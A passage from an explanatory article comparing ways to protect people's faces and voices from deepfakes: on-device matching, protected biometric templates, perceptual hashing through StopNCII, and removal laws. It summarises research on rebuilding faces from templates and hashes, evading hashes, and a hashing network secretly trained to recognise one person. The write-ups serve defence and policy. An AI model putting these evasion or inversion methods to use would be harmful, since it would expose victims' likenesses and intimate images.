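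Matching on the person's own device seems a serious alternative to Meta's server matching for suspected scam ads. The cook would still have to prove her identity to request a removal, but people whose phones found nothing would never have to send anyone an identity document.

### What can still go wrong on the phone

A likeness app that runs only on the phone lacks the identity check that YouTube uses to keep stalkers out. The app could require a live selfie, but a stalker controls the phone and might be able to interfere with that step. YouTube can also close an account it catches misusing its tool, but the maker of a fully local app would have no record of whom each user was searching for.

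A service that relies on a phone's answer has a similar problem. Ping Identity, which sells identity checks, describes fraud in which software replaces the camera's picture with a deepfake before the verification system receives it. The usual defence is to check that the picture came from a real camera, as Face ID's signed captures allow. An app that uses the ordinary camera may have a weaker guarantee of this. Malicious software on a phone could also read a likeness app's template while the app was using it, but that would expose one person's template rather than a million.

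Even without an attack, a backup can create the central copy that on-device matching is meant to avoid. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) states that Face ID data never leaves the device or goes into a backup, but this promise doesn't cover other companies' apps. A likeness app might include its template in the phone's cloud backup, and the selfies used to make the template may also be in the owner's online photo library.

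If someone loses a phone with Face ID, the finder can't read the face template, and the owner can delete it by erasing the phone remotely. Enrolling on a new phone takes only another scan. For a likeness app's user, someone at home who knows the passcode is a greater danger than a lost phone, because that person may be able to open the list of matches.

Software updates are harder to guard against because they come from the company that the user already trusts. Apple's hardware runs Secure Enclave software only if it has a valid signature, which keeps outsiders from replacing it, but Apple still decides what the next version does. Tools for Humanity can change its privacy policy at any time, though it promises advance notice of changes that affect users' rights. Its product chief, Tiago Sada, cites the project's open-source code as a reason for confidence. Published code helps only if outsiders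 can confirm that the app on people's phones was built from it.

On-device matching also depends on what phone a person owns. Face ID needs a special camera, and older or cheaper phones may lack secure storage for templates or process video too slowly. Deep Face also requires a visit to an Orb, so World offers to install Orbs in employers' offices. Enrolling with a platform works on less capable phones, because the platform's servers do the matching.

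## The case for server templates the operator cannot read

Supporters of protected templates want the platform to keep searching uploads on its own servers, but without the platform or a thief being able to read the faces it searches for. A service protects a template by transforming or encrypting it in a way that still allows comparisons. The cook would enrol once, and YouTube would check every new video for her, as it does now. But someone who copied the database could not learn from it what she looks like or where else she has enrolled.

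Websites already protect passwords in much this way. A careful site stores a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a password but extremely hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. This doesn't work for faces, because two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same numbers, and even the smallest difference produces an unrelated hash. Template protection aims to tolerate small differences while being as hard to reverse as a hash.

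### Rebuilding a face from its template

Template inversion turns a template, whose numbers nobody could recognise a person from, back into a picture. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) used an existing image generator that makes portraits of a person from a template. The generator accepts templates from only one recognition model, so they trained a small network to translate other models' templates into that format. A thief using this method would need a leaked template and a way to run photos through the model that made it, but would not need to know how the model works internally.

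The researchers tested the method on 1,000 people who had not appeared in the training pictures, taken from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity photos. They made five portraits from each template and counted how often four other recognition models accepted a portrait as the right person.

| Model that made the template | Average success | Range across the four checking models |
|---|---|---|
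| IRSE50 | 83.7% | 65.7% to 99.2% |
| IR152 | 77.2% | 58.4% to 95.0% |
| DCTDP | 84.4% | 68.4% to 98.5% |
| MinusFace | 67.6% | 44.5% to 96.5% |

DCTDP and MinusFace are privacy-preserving models, which hide a photo's visual content from the recognition system but leave the template unprotected. Hiding the photo made little difference to the attack on DCTDP. When the researchers skipped the translating network, average success fell to between 5% and 8%, so the portraits were not passing just because they looked like faces.

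These percentages overstate the danger somewhat. The checking models accepted one stranger in 100, which is far too loose for a large search, and a portrait that passes a software check might not fool the person's friends. Average success against IRSE50 also fell to 63% when the templates came from small, low-resolution pictures. But a selfie video gives a service good pictures, and the method takes under three seconds per portrait. Anyone deciding how to store templates should assume that a thief can get a usable likeness from many of them, even when the person has no pictures online.

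### Weaker evidence for voices

Researchers have found voices harder to rebuild. *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) describes an attack that produced speech resembling individual speakers, but the attacker had full access to the model's internals, and the targets were people whose speech had been used to train it. Most people who enrol with a service would not be in the model's training data.

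*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing text-to-speech systems that imitate a speaker from a voiceprint. Recognition software often gave the imitations scores typical of a different person's speech, even when the same software had made the voiceprint. The researchers therefore retrained a text-to-speech system to preserve the features that recognition software uses. Their simulated attacker had neither a recording of the target nor the target's voiceprint, and could only submit 50 recordings of other speech and see how similar to the target each one scored. The attacker estimated a voiceprint from those scores, then turned it into speech.

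This worked 62% to 92% of the time against five open-source recognition models at an ordinary threshold, and 17% to 60% of the time at a stricter one. A slower version, which kept adjusting the speech as new scores came in, succeeded against every model for all 100 voices tested, usually within 1,000 attempts.

The study is good evidence that a voiceprint contains enough information to make speech that recognition software accepts. It is weaker evidence about deployed services, because the researchers could not get permission to test commercial systems and did not try to beat liveness checks, which look for signs that a living person is speaking. They also did not test whether the speech would convince a relative. Cloning someone's voice is still easier from a stolen source recording than from a voiceprint.

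### What protection has to achieve

Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, list three goals, which they take from the international standard ISO/IEC 24745:

- Irreversibility: nobody can recover the original template from the protected one.
- Renewability: the operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a different one from the same face.
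- Unlinkability: nobody can tell that two protected templates in different databases belong to the same person.

Unlinkability matters to someone who enrols with YouTube under her own name and with another service under a pseudonym. If thieves stole both databases, they should not be able to join her two records by comparing templates.

None of the goals covers the selfie video. YouTube stores that video together with the template, so protecting the template alone would achieve little. The company would have to delete the recording after enrolment, or let the person's phone make and protect the template so that the recording never leaves the phone.

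### Scrambling templates with a key

The simplest family of methods puts each template through a formula with secret settings, called a key. PolyProtect, which researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland are adapting for humanitarian aid, is one of these keyed transforms. A small version works on the cook's three-number template from earlier, (0.6, 0.8, 0). Her key consists of three multipliers, 10, −20 and 30, and three powers, 2, 1 and 3. The operator raises each number to its power, multiplies it and adds up the results:

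- (10 × 0.6²) − (20 × 0.8) + (30 × 0³) = 3.6 − 16 + 0 = −12.4

The operator stores only −12.4. A thief who knows the key still can't tell which template produced that number, because many others produce it too, including (0, 0.62, 0). If the number leaks, the operator can issue a new key. A key with multipliers of −5, 40 and 7 and powers of 1, 3 and 2 gives 17.48 for the same face.

The real PolyProtect method works on groups of five numbers. It turns a template of 512 numbers into one of between 103 and 508, depending on how much the groups overlap. Nobody could work out 512 unknowns with certainty from 103 results, and PolyProtect's designers originally counted this as a reason to consider the method irreversible.

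A thief can, however, use any template close enough to match the original. In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) simulated an attacker who had the protected templates and the keys and used standard numerical software to search for close substitutes. With randomly chosen keys, 68% to 100% of the attempts produced a template that would match the real one at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

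The researchers' remedy is to attack each template before storing it. The operator picks a random key, tries to reverse the resulting template, and discards the key if the attempt succeeds. With keys that passed this test, the attacker's success rate fell below 5% in every setting the researchers tried.

Better keys make recognition less accurate and take a long time to find. At the recommended setting and the same false match rate, the share of true matches that one recognition model missed rose from 0.1% to 1.4% on studio photos, and from 1.1% to 5.8% on pictures from a camera inside a car. Finding a key took 25 to 30 minutes per person on average. Doing this for a million people would keep a thousand computers busy for about three weeks, which a large platform could afford.

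A more serious doubt is that the operator keeps a key because one particular attack failed on it, so a different attack might still work. Han and colleagues attacked PolyProtect with a trained network, and between 6% and 50% of their portraits passed, depending on the checking model. Their test came before the Idiap team published its key selection, so it doesn't show whether the better keys would resist this attack. Against another keyed transform, MLP-Hash, between 55% and 82% of the portraits passed, but everyone in that test had the same key, so the network could learn to undo a single transformation.

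Searching takes less computation if everyone enrolled in a likeness service shares one key, because the platform transforms each uploaded face once rather than once for every enrolled person. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, examined shared keys so that an aid agency could check whether someone had registered twice. They found three ways to choose a shared key that still resisted their own attack. But if a shared key leaks, the operator has to replace everyone's template at once, and an operator that kept no originals would have to ask every person to enrol again.

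### Turning a face into a password

A fuzzy extractor corrects the small differences between two readings of a face so both produce the same code. The operator can then hash that code like a password and has no secret key to guard.

Suppose the cook's template is the single number 37, and the operator's system rounds to the nearest ten. At enrolment it rounds 37 to 40 and stores the correction, 3, and a hash of 37. On the cook's next visit the camera reads 39. The system adds the correction to get 42, rounds to 40 and subtracts the correction to get 37, so the hashes match. If the camera reads 58 for a stranger, the same steps give 57, and the hashes differ.

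The stored correction is a weakness, because anyone who sees a 3 knows that the original number ends in 7. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, showed that real corrections leak far more. They trained an image generator on the corrections from three versions of an earlier scheme, then tested it on 1,000 people from each of three photo collections. An ordinary recognition model accepted between 61% and 99.8% of the rebuilt faces as the original person.

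They also proposed a replacement, Snapper-FE, which stores no correction. It divides the template into 21 blocks, rounds and hashes each one, and accepts a face if at least four blocks agree. None of the attacks they tried did better than random guessing. But without a correction, two similar readings can round in different directions, as 34 and 37 would in the example. On celebrity photos, the system accepted 84% of genuine matches, down from 91%, and 4% of strangers, up from 0.6%.

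For a login, the researchers could repair most of this damage by taking several pictures and using the majority result, which brought the false match rate below 2%. A likeness search could do the same with several frames of a video, but a false match rate near 2% would make the search useless. If a platform scanned 10 million faces a day, each enrolled person would get up to 200,000 false alerts a day. Current fuzzy extractors suit services that check whether one claimed person is present, but they can't support a search of a whole platform.

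### Comparing numbers that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. A toy version, which is not secure, gives the idea. Multiply the cook's template by ten to get (6, 8), leaving out the zero, and hide the two numbers by adding 70 and 30. The platform stores (76, 38). Now someone uploads a video containing a face with the features (8, 6):

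- The platform computes (8 × 76) + (6 × 38) = 836.
- The person who holds the key knows that the hiding numbers contributed (8 × 70) + (6 × 30) = 740.
- Subtracting 740 leaves 96, which is the score of 0.96 from the earlier example, multiplied by 100.

The platform computed the score without learning the score or the cook's numbers. In a real scheme, the key holder can decrypt the answer without knowing anything about the uploaded face. Encryption barely reduces accuracy, because the system computes essentially the same score as before.

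The protection depends on who holds the key. Rahimi and colleagues point out that an intruder who breaks into a server that stores both the templates and the key can decrypt the templates. They therefore assume that the key stays with the device that takes the picture. For a likeness search, the key could stay on the cook's phone or with a separate organisation. The Idiap team rejected homomorphic encryption for aid work partly because it couldn't guarantee safe storage for a key in a volatile setting.

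The team's other reason was the amount of computing required. In one experiment, Rahimi and colleagues made 4,000 comparisons with an open-source encrypted matcher in 3,692 seconds, or about 0.9 seconds each. At that speed, the 10 trillion daily comparisons in the earlier example would need more than 100 million computers. Newer systems are faster, and engineers can pack many templates together and compare them in one operation. But even with a thousandfold improvement, the platform would still need about 100,000 computers. Meta's narrower search looks much more practical, since with the same improvement, comparing 10,000 suspicious faces with 500,000 public figures would take about 50 computers.

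Another approach is to split the computation between organisations so that none of them holds a readable template. To divide the template (6, 8), the cook's phone picks two random numbers, say 50 and 12, and sends them to server A. It sends the remainder, −44 and −4, to server B. When the same face arrives, each server works on its own share:

- Server A: (8 × 50) + (6 × 12) = 472
- Server B: (8 × −44) + (6 × −4) = −376
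- Total: 472 − 376 = 96

Either share alone looks random. The servers can also compare the hidden total with the threshold and reveal only whether it passes, though they have to exchange messages to do so. World uses this kind of secure multi-party computation for its iris codes. No single organisation holds a key to the templates, but anyone who obtains all the shares can recover the templates by adding them together, so the protection fails if the operators collude or one intruder breaks into all their servers.

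Splitting templates between servers protects them only if the shares are random. A company might claim to split templates when it only cuts each one in two and stores the halves on different servers. Han and colleagues tested what a thief could do with part of a template. They made portraits using less than 30% of each template, and about a third of the portraits passed one of the checking models.

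The four families have very different costs:

| Method | Who holds the secret | Accuracy | Time | Storage for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyProtect with selected keys | The operator | Misses rise from 0.1% to 1.4% on studio photos | Up to 30 minutes to enrol | 255 numbers instead of 512 |
| Snapper-FE fuzzy extractor | Nobody, as there is no secret key | Genuine matches fall from 91% to 84% on celebrity photos | About a thousandth of a second per check | 21 short hashes and the public settings for them |
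| Homomorphic encryption | The enrolled person or a separate organisation | Almost unchanged | About 0.9 seconds per comparison in one open-source system | More than an ordinary template |
| Split between servers | Several organisations together | Almost unchanged | Messages between servers for each comparison | A full-length share on every server |

Splitting templates across servers requires little storage. At four bytes per number, three servers would need about 6 gigabytes in total for a million people.

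### Rebuilding a template from yes or no

Even perfect encryption can leave a template exposed, because a matcher has to reveal some information to be useful. Rahimi and colleagues showed that an attacker could rebuild a template from a system's accept or reject decisions alone.

The principle is like finding the centre of a hidden circle. Someone who can test whether any chosen point lies inside the circle can locate points on its edge, and three of those determine the centre. The enrolled template is at the centre of a similar region, because the system accepts everything within a certain distance of it. Finding a template of 512 numbers requires 513 points on the edge. The researchers used 20 attempts to locate each point, plus 100 or 1,000 to find an initial input that the system accepted, for a total of about 10,400 to 11,300 attempts.

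They tested this on 300 people from a standard collection of face photos, then used an image generator to turn the recovered templates into portraits. In the easiest test, where the system used the same recognition model and compared each portrait with the person's enrolment photo, more than 98% passed. When the researchers used a different model and a different photo of the person, between 34% and 80% passed, depending on the model and the threshold. This range is a better guide to what a thief could do with the portrait at another company.

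The team did not run the full encrypted process for the yes-or-no experiment. This hardly weakens the result, because a correct encrypted matcher makes the same decisions as an ordinary one. Stronger encryption would not stop the attack, which doesn't depend on breaking it. But the attacker has to be able to run photos through the recognition model and submit chosen lists of numbers directly to the matcher, which someone standing in front of a phone's camera can't do.

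In a later paper, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), the same team cut the number of attempts from about 10,000 to about 2,000 by using a generator trained on faces. Most lists of 512 numbers don't correspond to any possible face, so the generator can rule out most of the candidates. If the system also revealed its similarity scores, an attacker who could choose what to submit needed only about 50 attempts.

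A service can make such attacks harder by keeping scores secret, but Hwang and colleagues note that cloud services often send a score even when the screen shows only yes or no. A service can also limit attempts. Face ID requires a passcode after five failures, which would stop an attack that needs 2,000 attempts. Rahimi and colleagues suggest watching for attempts that cluster around the threshold and varying the threshold slightly at random. The random variation would blur the edge of the region but also cause some wrong decisions.

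### Who learns the result of a likeness search

Anyone who attempts a login learns whether it worked. A likeness search reports its matches to the enrolled person, so an attacker who uploads videos to YouTube learns much less. The attacker finds out about a match only if the enrolled person files a claim or asks for removal. If nothing happens, the system may have found no match, or the enrolled person may have archived the video or not looked at their queue. To collect 2,000 answers, the attacker would have to post 2,000 videos of carefully altered faces and hope that the enrolled person responded promptly and consistently to all of them.

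Automatic blocking gives an attacker more information. When Meta's search leads it to block a scam ad, the advertiser can see that the ad has not run. The signal is ambiguous, because Meta could have blocked the ad for another reason. But the scammer receives it without anyone else having to act, and a persistent scammer can submit many ads.

The operator is in a far better position than either. A member of the platform's staff who could feed numbers into the matcher and see the results could rebuild a template without obtaining the decryption key. A limit on attempts would not help, because the ordinary search already compares each template with 10 million faces a day, and 2,000 more comparisons would be hard to notice. Every false alert from that search also supplies a face that the system accepts as the cook's, which is the first step in rebuilding the template.

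An operator therefore can't claim that its encrypted templates are unreadable if it can both choose what goes into the comparison and see the results.

Results could go to the cook's phone in an encrypted form that only the phone could open. At one byte per face, they would total 10 megabytes a day, and encryption would increase that. YouTube would still learn of a match when she opened the video or asked for its removal, but it would no longer have a complete log of where her face appears. Managers and agents would need their own access to the key.

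Alternatively, a second organisation could hold the key or one share of each template. It could require proof that every face came from a real upload, and refuse to continue if the comparison scores began to cluster around the threshold. This seems the most promising defence against a dishonest employee, because the employee would need an accomplice in another organisation. It works only if the second organisation is independent. A subsidiary with the same managers and system administrators would add very little protection.

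Hiding templates also makes it harder to keep stalkers out. If the cook's phone encrypts her template before sending it, YouTube can't check that it matches her identity document, and a stalker could submit somebody else's face. An outside identity checker could compare the face with the document, sign the encrypted template and delete its copies. The cook would then have to trust the checker with her face and document for a few minutes, rather than YouTube for years.

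How much this would protect someone depends on what recordings of them the platform already has. YouTube could compute a readable template from the videos on the cook's channel at any time. Encrypting the template she enrolled would protect her if a thief took only the enrolment database, but it would not stop YouTube from recognising her. A person who has never posted a video would gain much more.

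## The case for matching reported files instead of people

The cook already has the diet-pill video because a viewer told her about it. If she wants the other copies taken down, a platform can compute a short code from the video and compare it with the codes for everything else on the site. She would not have to send a selfie or an identity document, and the platform would not need a template of her face.

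Matching reported files suits someone who has just learned that a classmate or former partner posted a sexual deepfake of her. Her most urgent problem is that the same file is spreading to other accounts and sites. Asking her for a face video at that moment would put more of her personal data in strangers' hands. File matching also searches only for copies of what she reported, whereas a face search would return harmless clips of her too.

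Matching files also avoids scanning the faces of people who never signed up, because software can compare files without checking whether a picture contains a face.

### How a picture becomes a short code

The cryptographic hashes that websites use for passwords are poor at matching copies of a reported picture, because changing one pixel changes the hash completely. They are good for proving that two files are identical, but many copies of a fake are not identical, because platforms often recompress uploads and people crop what they share.

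A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. A typical method has four steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a small grid of grey squares, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. Transform the grid into measurements of broad patterns, such as how much brighter the top is than the bottom.
3. Turn each measurement into a bit: 1 if it is above a cut-off, 0 if it is below.
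4. Compare two pictures by counting the bits that differ.

Suppose that shrinking leaves only four squares, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The reported picture has 200 and 180 in its top row, and 90 and 50 in its bottom row. With a cut-off of zero, three patterns give three bits:

- Left minus right: (200 + 90) − (180 + 50) = 60, so the bit is 1
- Top minus bottom: (200 + 180) − (90 + 50) = 240, so the bit is 1
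- One diagonal minus the other: (200 + 50) − (180 + 90) = −20, so the bit is 0

The hash is 110. The table applies the same steps to three more pictures.

| Picture | Four squares | Measurements | Hash | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported picture | 200, 180, 90, 50 | 60, 240, −20 | 110 | – |
| Brighter, recompressed copy | 221, 199, 111, 70 | 63, 239, −19 | 110 | 0 |
| Copy with a white caption in one corner | 200, 180, 90, 95 | 15, 195, 25 | 111 | 1 |
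| New fake of the same woman | 60, 150, 120, 170 | −140, −80, −40 | 000 | 2 |

A service that tolerates one differing bit would find both copies. It would miss the new fake of the same woman because the hash describes the layout of light and dark rather than the person.

Real hashes are much longer. PDQ, which Meta launched in 2019, shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 squares and produces a 256-bit hash. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and a common rule treats two pictures as copies if no more than 31 bits differ. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the number that differ would usually fall between about 112 and 144, so an accidental match would be extraordinarily unlikely. Accidental matches are more common than that because real pictures often share a layout, such as a pale face in the middle of a dark frame.

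To find copies of a reported video, a service can hash still frames taken at intervals and look for a run of matches. It can match sound in a similar way using audio fingerprints, so it could find reposts of a cloned-voice recording without a voiceprint.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and StopNCII

Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known images of child sexual abuse. It measures how brightness changes across a grid and produces a 1,152-bit hash, more than four times as long as PDQ's.

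Organisations that fight such abuse share lists of hashes with companies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has a list of 3,224,085 hashes, according to its *All-time hash data*. Its staff assess each picture or video before adding it. Companies can then block copies without anyone having to look at the material again.

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, applies the same idea to intimate pictures of adults, real or fake. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* explains that the person's own device computes the hash and sends only that to the service. Partner companies compare the hash with pictures on their platforms, and can remove matches that break their rules and block further uploads.

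The device does very little computing because it processes one picture that the victim chose, rather than a day's worth of YouTube uploads. The picture never leaves her control.

By November 2025, people had used StopNCII to protect 2 million images, 97% more than in 2024, and it had supported over 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The social network Bluesky had just joined. The 2 million figure counts images that people registered. People can register an image as a precaution, so each counts once, whether it never appears online or partners remove it from fifty accounts. The announcement gives no number of removals, so StopNCII has the same gap in its evidence as YouTube's tool.

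Matching reported files takes little computing power. At 32 bytes each, 2 million PDQ hashes take up 64 megabytes. Checking 10 million new pictures a day against all of them would take 20 trillion comparisons, but each comparison only counts differing bits. A computer that made 500 million comparisons a second would finish in about 11 hours. The encrypted face matcher that Rahimi and colleagues timed would need more than 100 million computers to make half as many comparisons.

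A hash protects someone only where a company checks for it, and a site that makes its money from sexual deepfakes has little reason to do so. Google was slower to join StopNCII than much of the industry, according to O'Brien's *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery*, but it has announced that it will use StopNCII's hashes in its search engine. That could make copies harder to find even on sites that refuse to cooperate.

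The victim also needs the file. A woman who hears that a fake of her is circulating in a private group may have no way to get a copy, and a woman who has one may want to delete it. Meta plans to help by using StopNCII to give other companies hashes of intimate images it has removed from its own apps, according to a statement that SWGfL published. A victim who reported a picture on Instagram would not have to report it again to each of them.

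### When someone makes a new fake

The main weakness of matching files is that someone has to find the first copy another way. A friend may send it to the victim, or a search for the victim's name or face may find it. If the person who made the fake makes another from a different photo, the new file has an unrelated hash, so the victim has to start again.

This weakness matters more as fakes get easier to make. Report Remove, a UK service, lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, IWF analysts confirmed child sexual abuse material in 221 reports of suspected faked images in the whole of 2025 and 268 in the first half of 2026. The figures include images edited without AI, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service. But if one person can make dozens of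 different pictures of a classmate in an afternoon, hashing each one after it appears will not keep up.

Some new fakes do resemble a known file. Suppose a scammer takes a real episode of the cook's show and changes only her lips and voice. Her mouth covers a small part of the frame, so shrinking the picture would remove most of the difference, and hashes of her own episodes could probably find the fake. They would also find every genuine clip that fans have reposted, and someone would have to separate the fakes from the real clips. This would help a creator who has published hundreds of videos and fears altered versions of them, but it would not detect a video generated from scratch.

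Matching files is therefore an alternative to face search only for removing further copies of a reported file, where it has a clear advantage. It cannot replace face search when a person wants to find fakes that nobody has told her about.

### What a hash reveals about the picture

A victim who sends a hash of an intimate picture trusts that nobody can turn it back into the picture. Microsoft originally described PhotoDNA hashes as irreversible, but according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), a blog post later suggested that they might contain enough information to reconstruct images. The programmer Anish Athalye built Ribosome, a machine-learning tool that reconstructs images from the hashes.

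*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) extended the attack to PDQ and to NeuralHash, Apple's hashing system. As in template inversion, software learns to produce an approximate picture from the hash alone. The paper also describes earlier work in which software tried to infer only what kind of thing a picture showed, and was right for up to 52% of hashes in some categories.

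A picture rebuilt from a hash is likely to reveal much less than a face rebuilt from a template, because a template is designed to preserve what distinguishes one person from another, while a hash preserves the arrangement of light and dark areas. A PDQ hash is 256 bits, the same amount of data as 32 characters of plain text. It might reveal that a picture shows a person lying on a bed. A generator could add a convincing face, but most of the detail in that face would come from the generator's training pictures.

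A stolen list of hashes could do harm even if nobody could rebuild the pictures from it. A former partner who already had a picture could hash it, look for the hash in the list and learn that the woman in the picture had reported it. Long, random-looking hashes don't prevent this, because anyone with the picture and the hashing software can compute the same hash.

Services could reduce both risks by comparing hashes without revealing them, as some systems do with templates. World already splits its iris codes between servers, and hashes are similarly short strings of bits. Protecting a list of reported pictures this way looks far more practical than encrypting a search for faces, though partners would have to send a query about each upload instead of downloading the list.

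In *Martell v. X Corp.*, an Illinois court considered whether computing a PhotoDNA hash of a photo that shows a face counts as collecting biometric data.

### Avoiding a match and forcing a false one

Someone who wants a fake to stay up can try to change its hash without visibly changing the picture. In the small example above, a caption in one corner flipped one of three bits. An attacker who knows how the hash works can search for much less noticeable changes that flip enough bits to pass the threshold. Earlier researchers found that PhotoDNA and PDQ were not robust against such attacks.

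*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* reported more encouraging results. The systems it tested held up better when attackers had limited attempts and had to avoid spoiling the picture. That describes many people who repost a fake, since they want others to recognise the victim and may not care enough to run special software. The results are less reassuring about a determined harasser. A platform can loosen the matching threshold to catch more altered copies, but it will then match more unrelated pictures.

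Attackers can also adjust a harmless picture until it has the same hash as a forbidden one. They could send it to someone whose account they want suspended, or flood moderators with false matches. Someone could also submit the hash of an embarrassing news photo and describe it as an intimate image, and StopNCII couldn't check the description because it never receives the picture.

The partner company can check a report because it has the matching upload. StopNCII's partners decide whether a picture breaks their own rules, and a moderator who looked at the news photo would leave it up. This protects against false reports only if someone looks at each match. If a company removes matches automatically to save time, anyone who submits a hash can get the matching picture taken down.

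### Hashing software that secretly looks for a face

PDQ is a fixed algorithm that anyone can read. NeuralHash uses a neural network, and training determines how that network turns pictures into bits. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) showed that whoever trains such a network can make it perform a second task.

The researchers were concerned about client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks pictures against a list of illegal ones before the owner sends them. Supporters see it as a way to stop illegal pictures without breaking the encryption on messages. The researchers trained one network to give similar hashes both to copies of a picture, as usual, and to different photos of one chosen person. An operator could then start looking for that person by adding just one illegal-looking image to the list, made so that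 its hash would match the person's photos.

The network recognised the chosen person about two-thirds of the time and was still as good as an ordinary network at detecting copies. It did not work as a general face recognition system, so testing it on other people's faces would have revealed nothing suspicious. The team concluded that such software could turn billions of devices "into tools to locate targeted individuals".

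The study shows that this is possible but gives no evidence that anyone has done it. The attacker must control both the network's training and at least one entry on the list. But outsiders would have trouble checking the list, because they can't inspect illegal pictures, and a hash doesn't show why someone added it.

StopNCII limits this danger because the victim's device hashes only the picture she selects, and partners scan uploads on their own platforms rather than everyone's private photos. A platform could already search its uploads for a face, openly or secretly, with ordinary face recognition. The claim that file matching involves no biometrics is still easier to verify for a published formula such as PDQ than for a trained network. A service that uses a network could publish it and let an independent body approve additions to the list, though even experts may struggle to find a hidden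 purpose in the network by inspecting it.

### Removal laws that don't require a face

Someone who finds a fake can usually ask for its removal without enrolling anywhere. The cook could report the diet-pill video today through YouTube's privacy complaint process, though she would have to report each copy separately.

US law now requires more of platforms when the fakes are sexual. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's duties for platforms took effect in May 2026, and that month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) reprints the agency's advice to victims. Covered platforms must let people report intimate images, including deepfakes, and must remove the images and copies of them within 48 hours. People can complain to the FTC about platforms that don't comply.

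Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* asks for a signature, enough information to find the content, a good-faith statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. It doesn't ask for a face video or voice sample. This makes the process quick for victims but gives the platform less protection against impostors than YouTube's identity check. A small site with 48 hours to respond may remove whatever someone reports rather than investigate.

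The Act's duty to look for copies suits hashing, but it covers only "known identical copies". A cryptographic hash would find exact duplicates, but it is arguable whether a cropped or recompressed version counts as identical. A platform that wants to help victims would use a perceptual hash to catch those versions too. The Act doesn't help the cook, because nothing in the diet-pill video is intimate.

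Denmark wants to protect people against a wider range of fakes. On 8 October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people's looks or voices without their consent. Stampe hoped it would take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). An earlier draft would have taken effect in July. The European Commission sent Denmark comments on that draft in February, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

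The bill would work through complaints about particular files. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, someone who reports content must explain precisely and with good support why it is illegal, as the European Parliament's research service explained when discussing the earlier draft (EPRS, 2026). That is difficult when no law clearly forbids a fake. If Denmark made unauthorised imitations illegal, a Danish cook could cite that law in her notice, even if the video was neither sexual nor defamatory.

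Satire would be hard to handle with file matching. Stampe told B.T. that someone had turned one of her photos into a video of her speaking, and that a satire label didn't make it less intrusive. She expects courts to decide which fakes are satire and which are only presented as satire. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the exception for satire and political criticism wouldn't cover misinformation that seriously endangers others. Hash matching can't distinguish satire from other uses of the same file. If a court finds one copy lawful because a comedy site posted it as a joke, the same file might still be unlawful in a scammer's advertisement.

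The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, the US likeness bill that YouTube supports, on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). By mid-July, the full Senate had not yet voted on it (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

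The bill's effect on enrolment depends on what platforms would have to look for. The version introduced in 2025 relied on a digital fingerprint, in effect a hash, to find further uploads of a fake already reported. A platform could do that without knowing anyone's face. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) describes the newer bill as a broader duty to monitor AI-generated likenesses, with liability of up to $750,000 per work. If the final law also made platforms responsible for fakes that nobody has reported, which a hash cannot find, they would have a strong financial reason to ask many more people for reference faces and voices.

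## The case for proving which recordings are genuine

Supporters of provenance start from the genuine recordings, whereas face search and file matching start from the fakes. Provenance is signed information about where a recording came from and how people edited it. The cook would sign her real episodes, and AI companies would mark whatever their generators produce. A viewer who came across the diet-pill video could look for her signature or a generator's mark. This would not require a template of her face or scans of strangers' faces.

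Supporters also expect signatures to outlast software that looks for flaws in fakes. The ACLU of Florida describes an arms race in which any tool good enough to find those flaws can probably also help to remove them. Signatures don't depend on flaws, and however good generators become, they can't sign a recording as someone without that person's secret key.

Signing also helps against false claims that a real recording is fake, which none of the other four designs does. If a journalist films a politician taking a bribe, the politician can call the footage a deepfake, but a signature made at the moment of recording makes that claim harder to believe.

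### How a digital signature works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The group calls its signed records Content Credentials.

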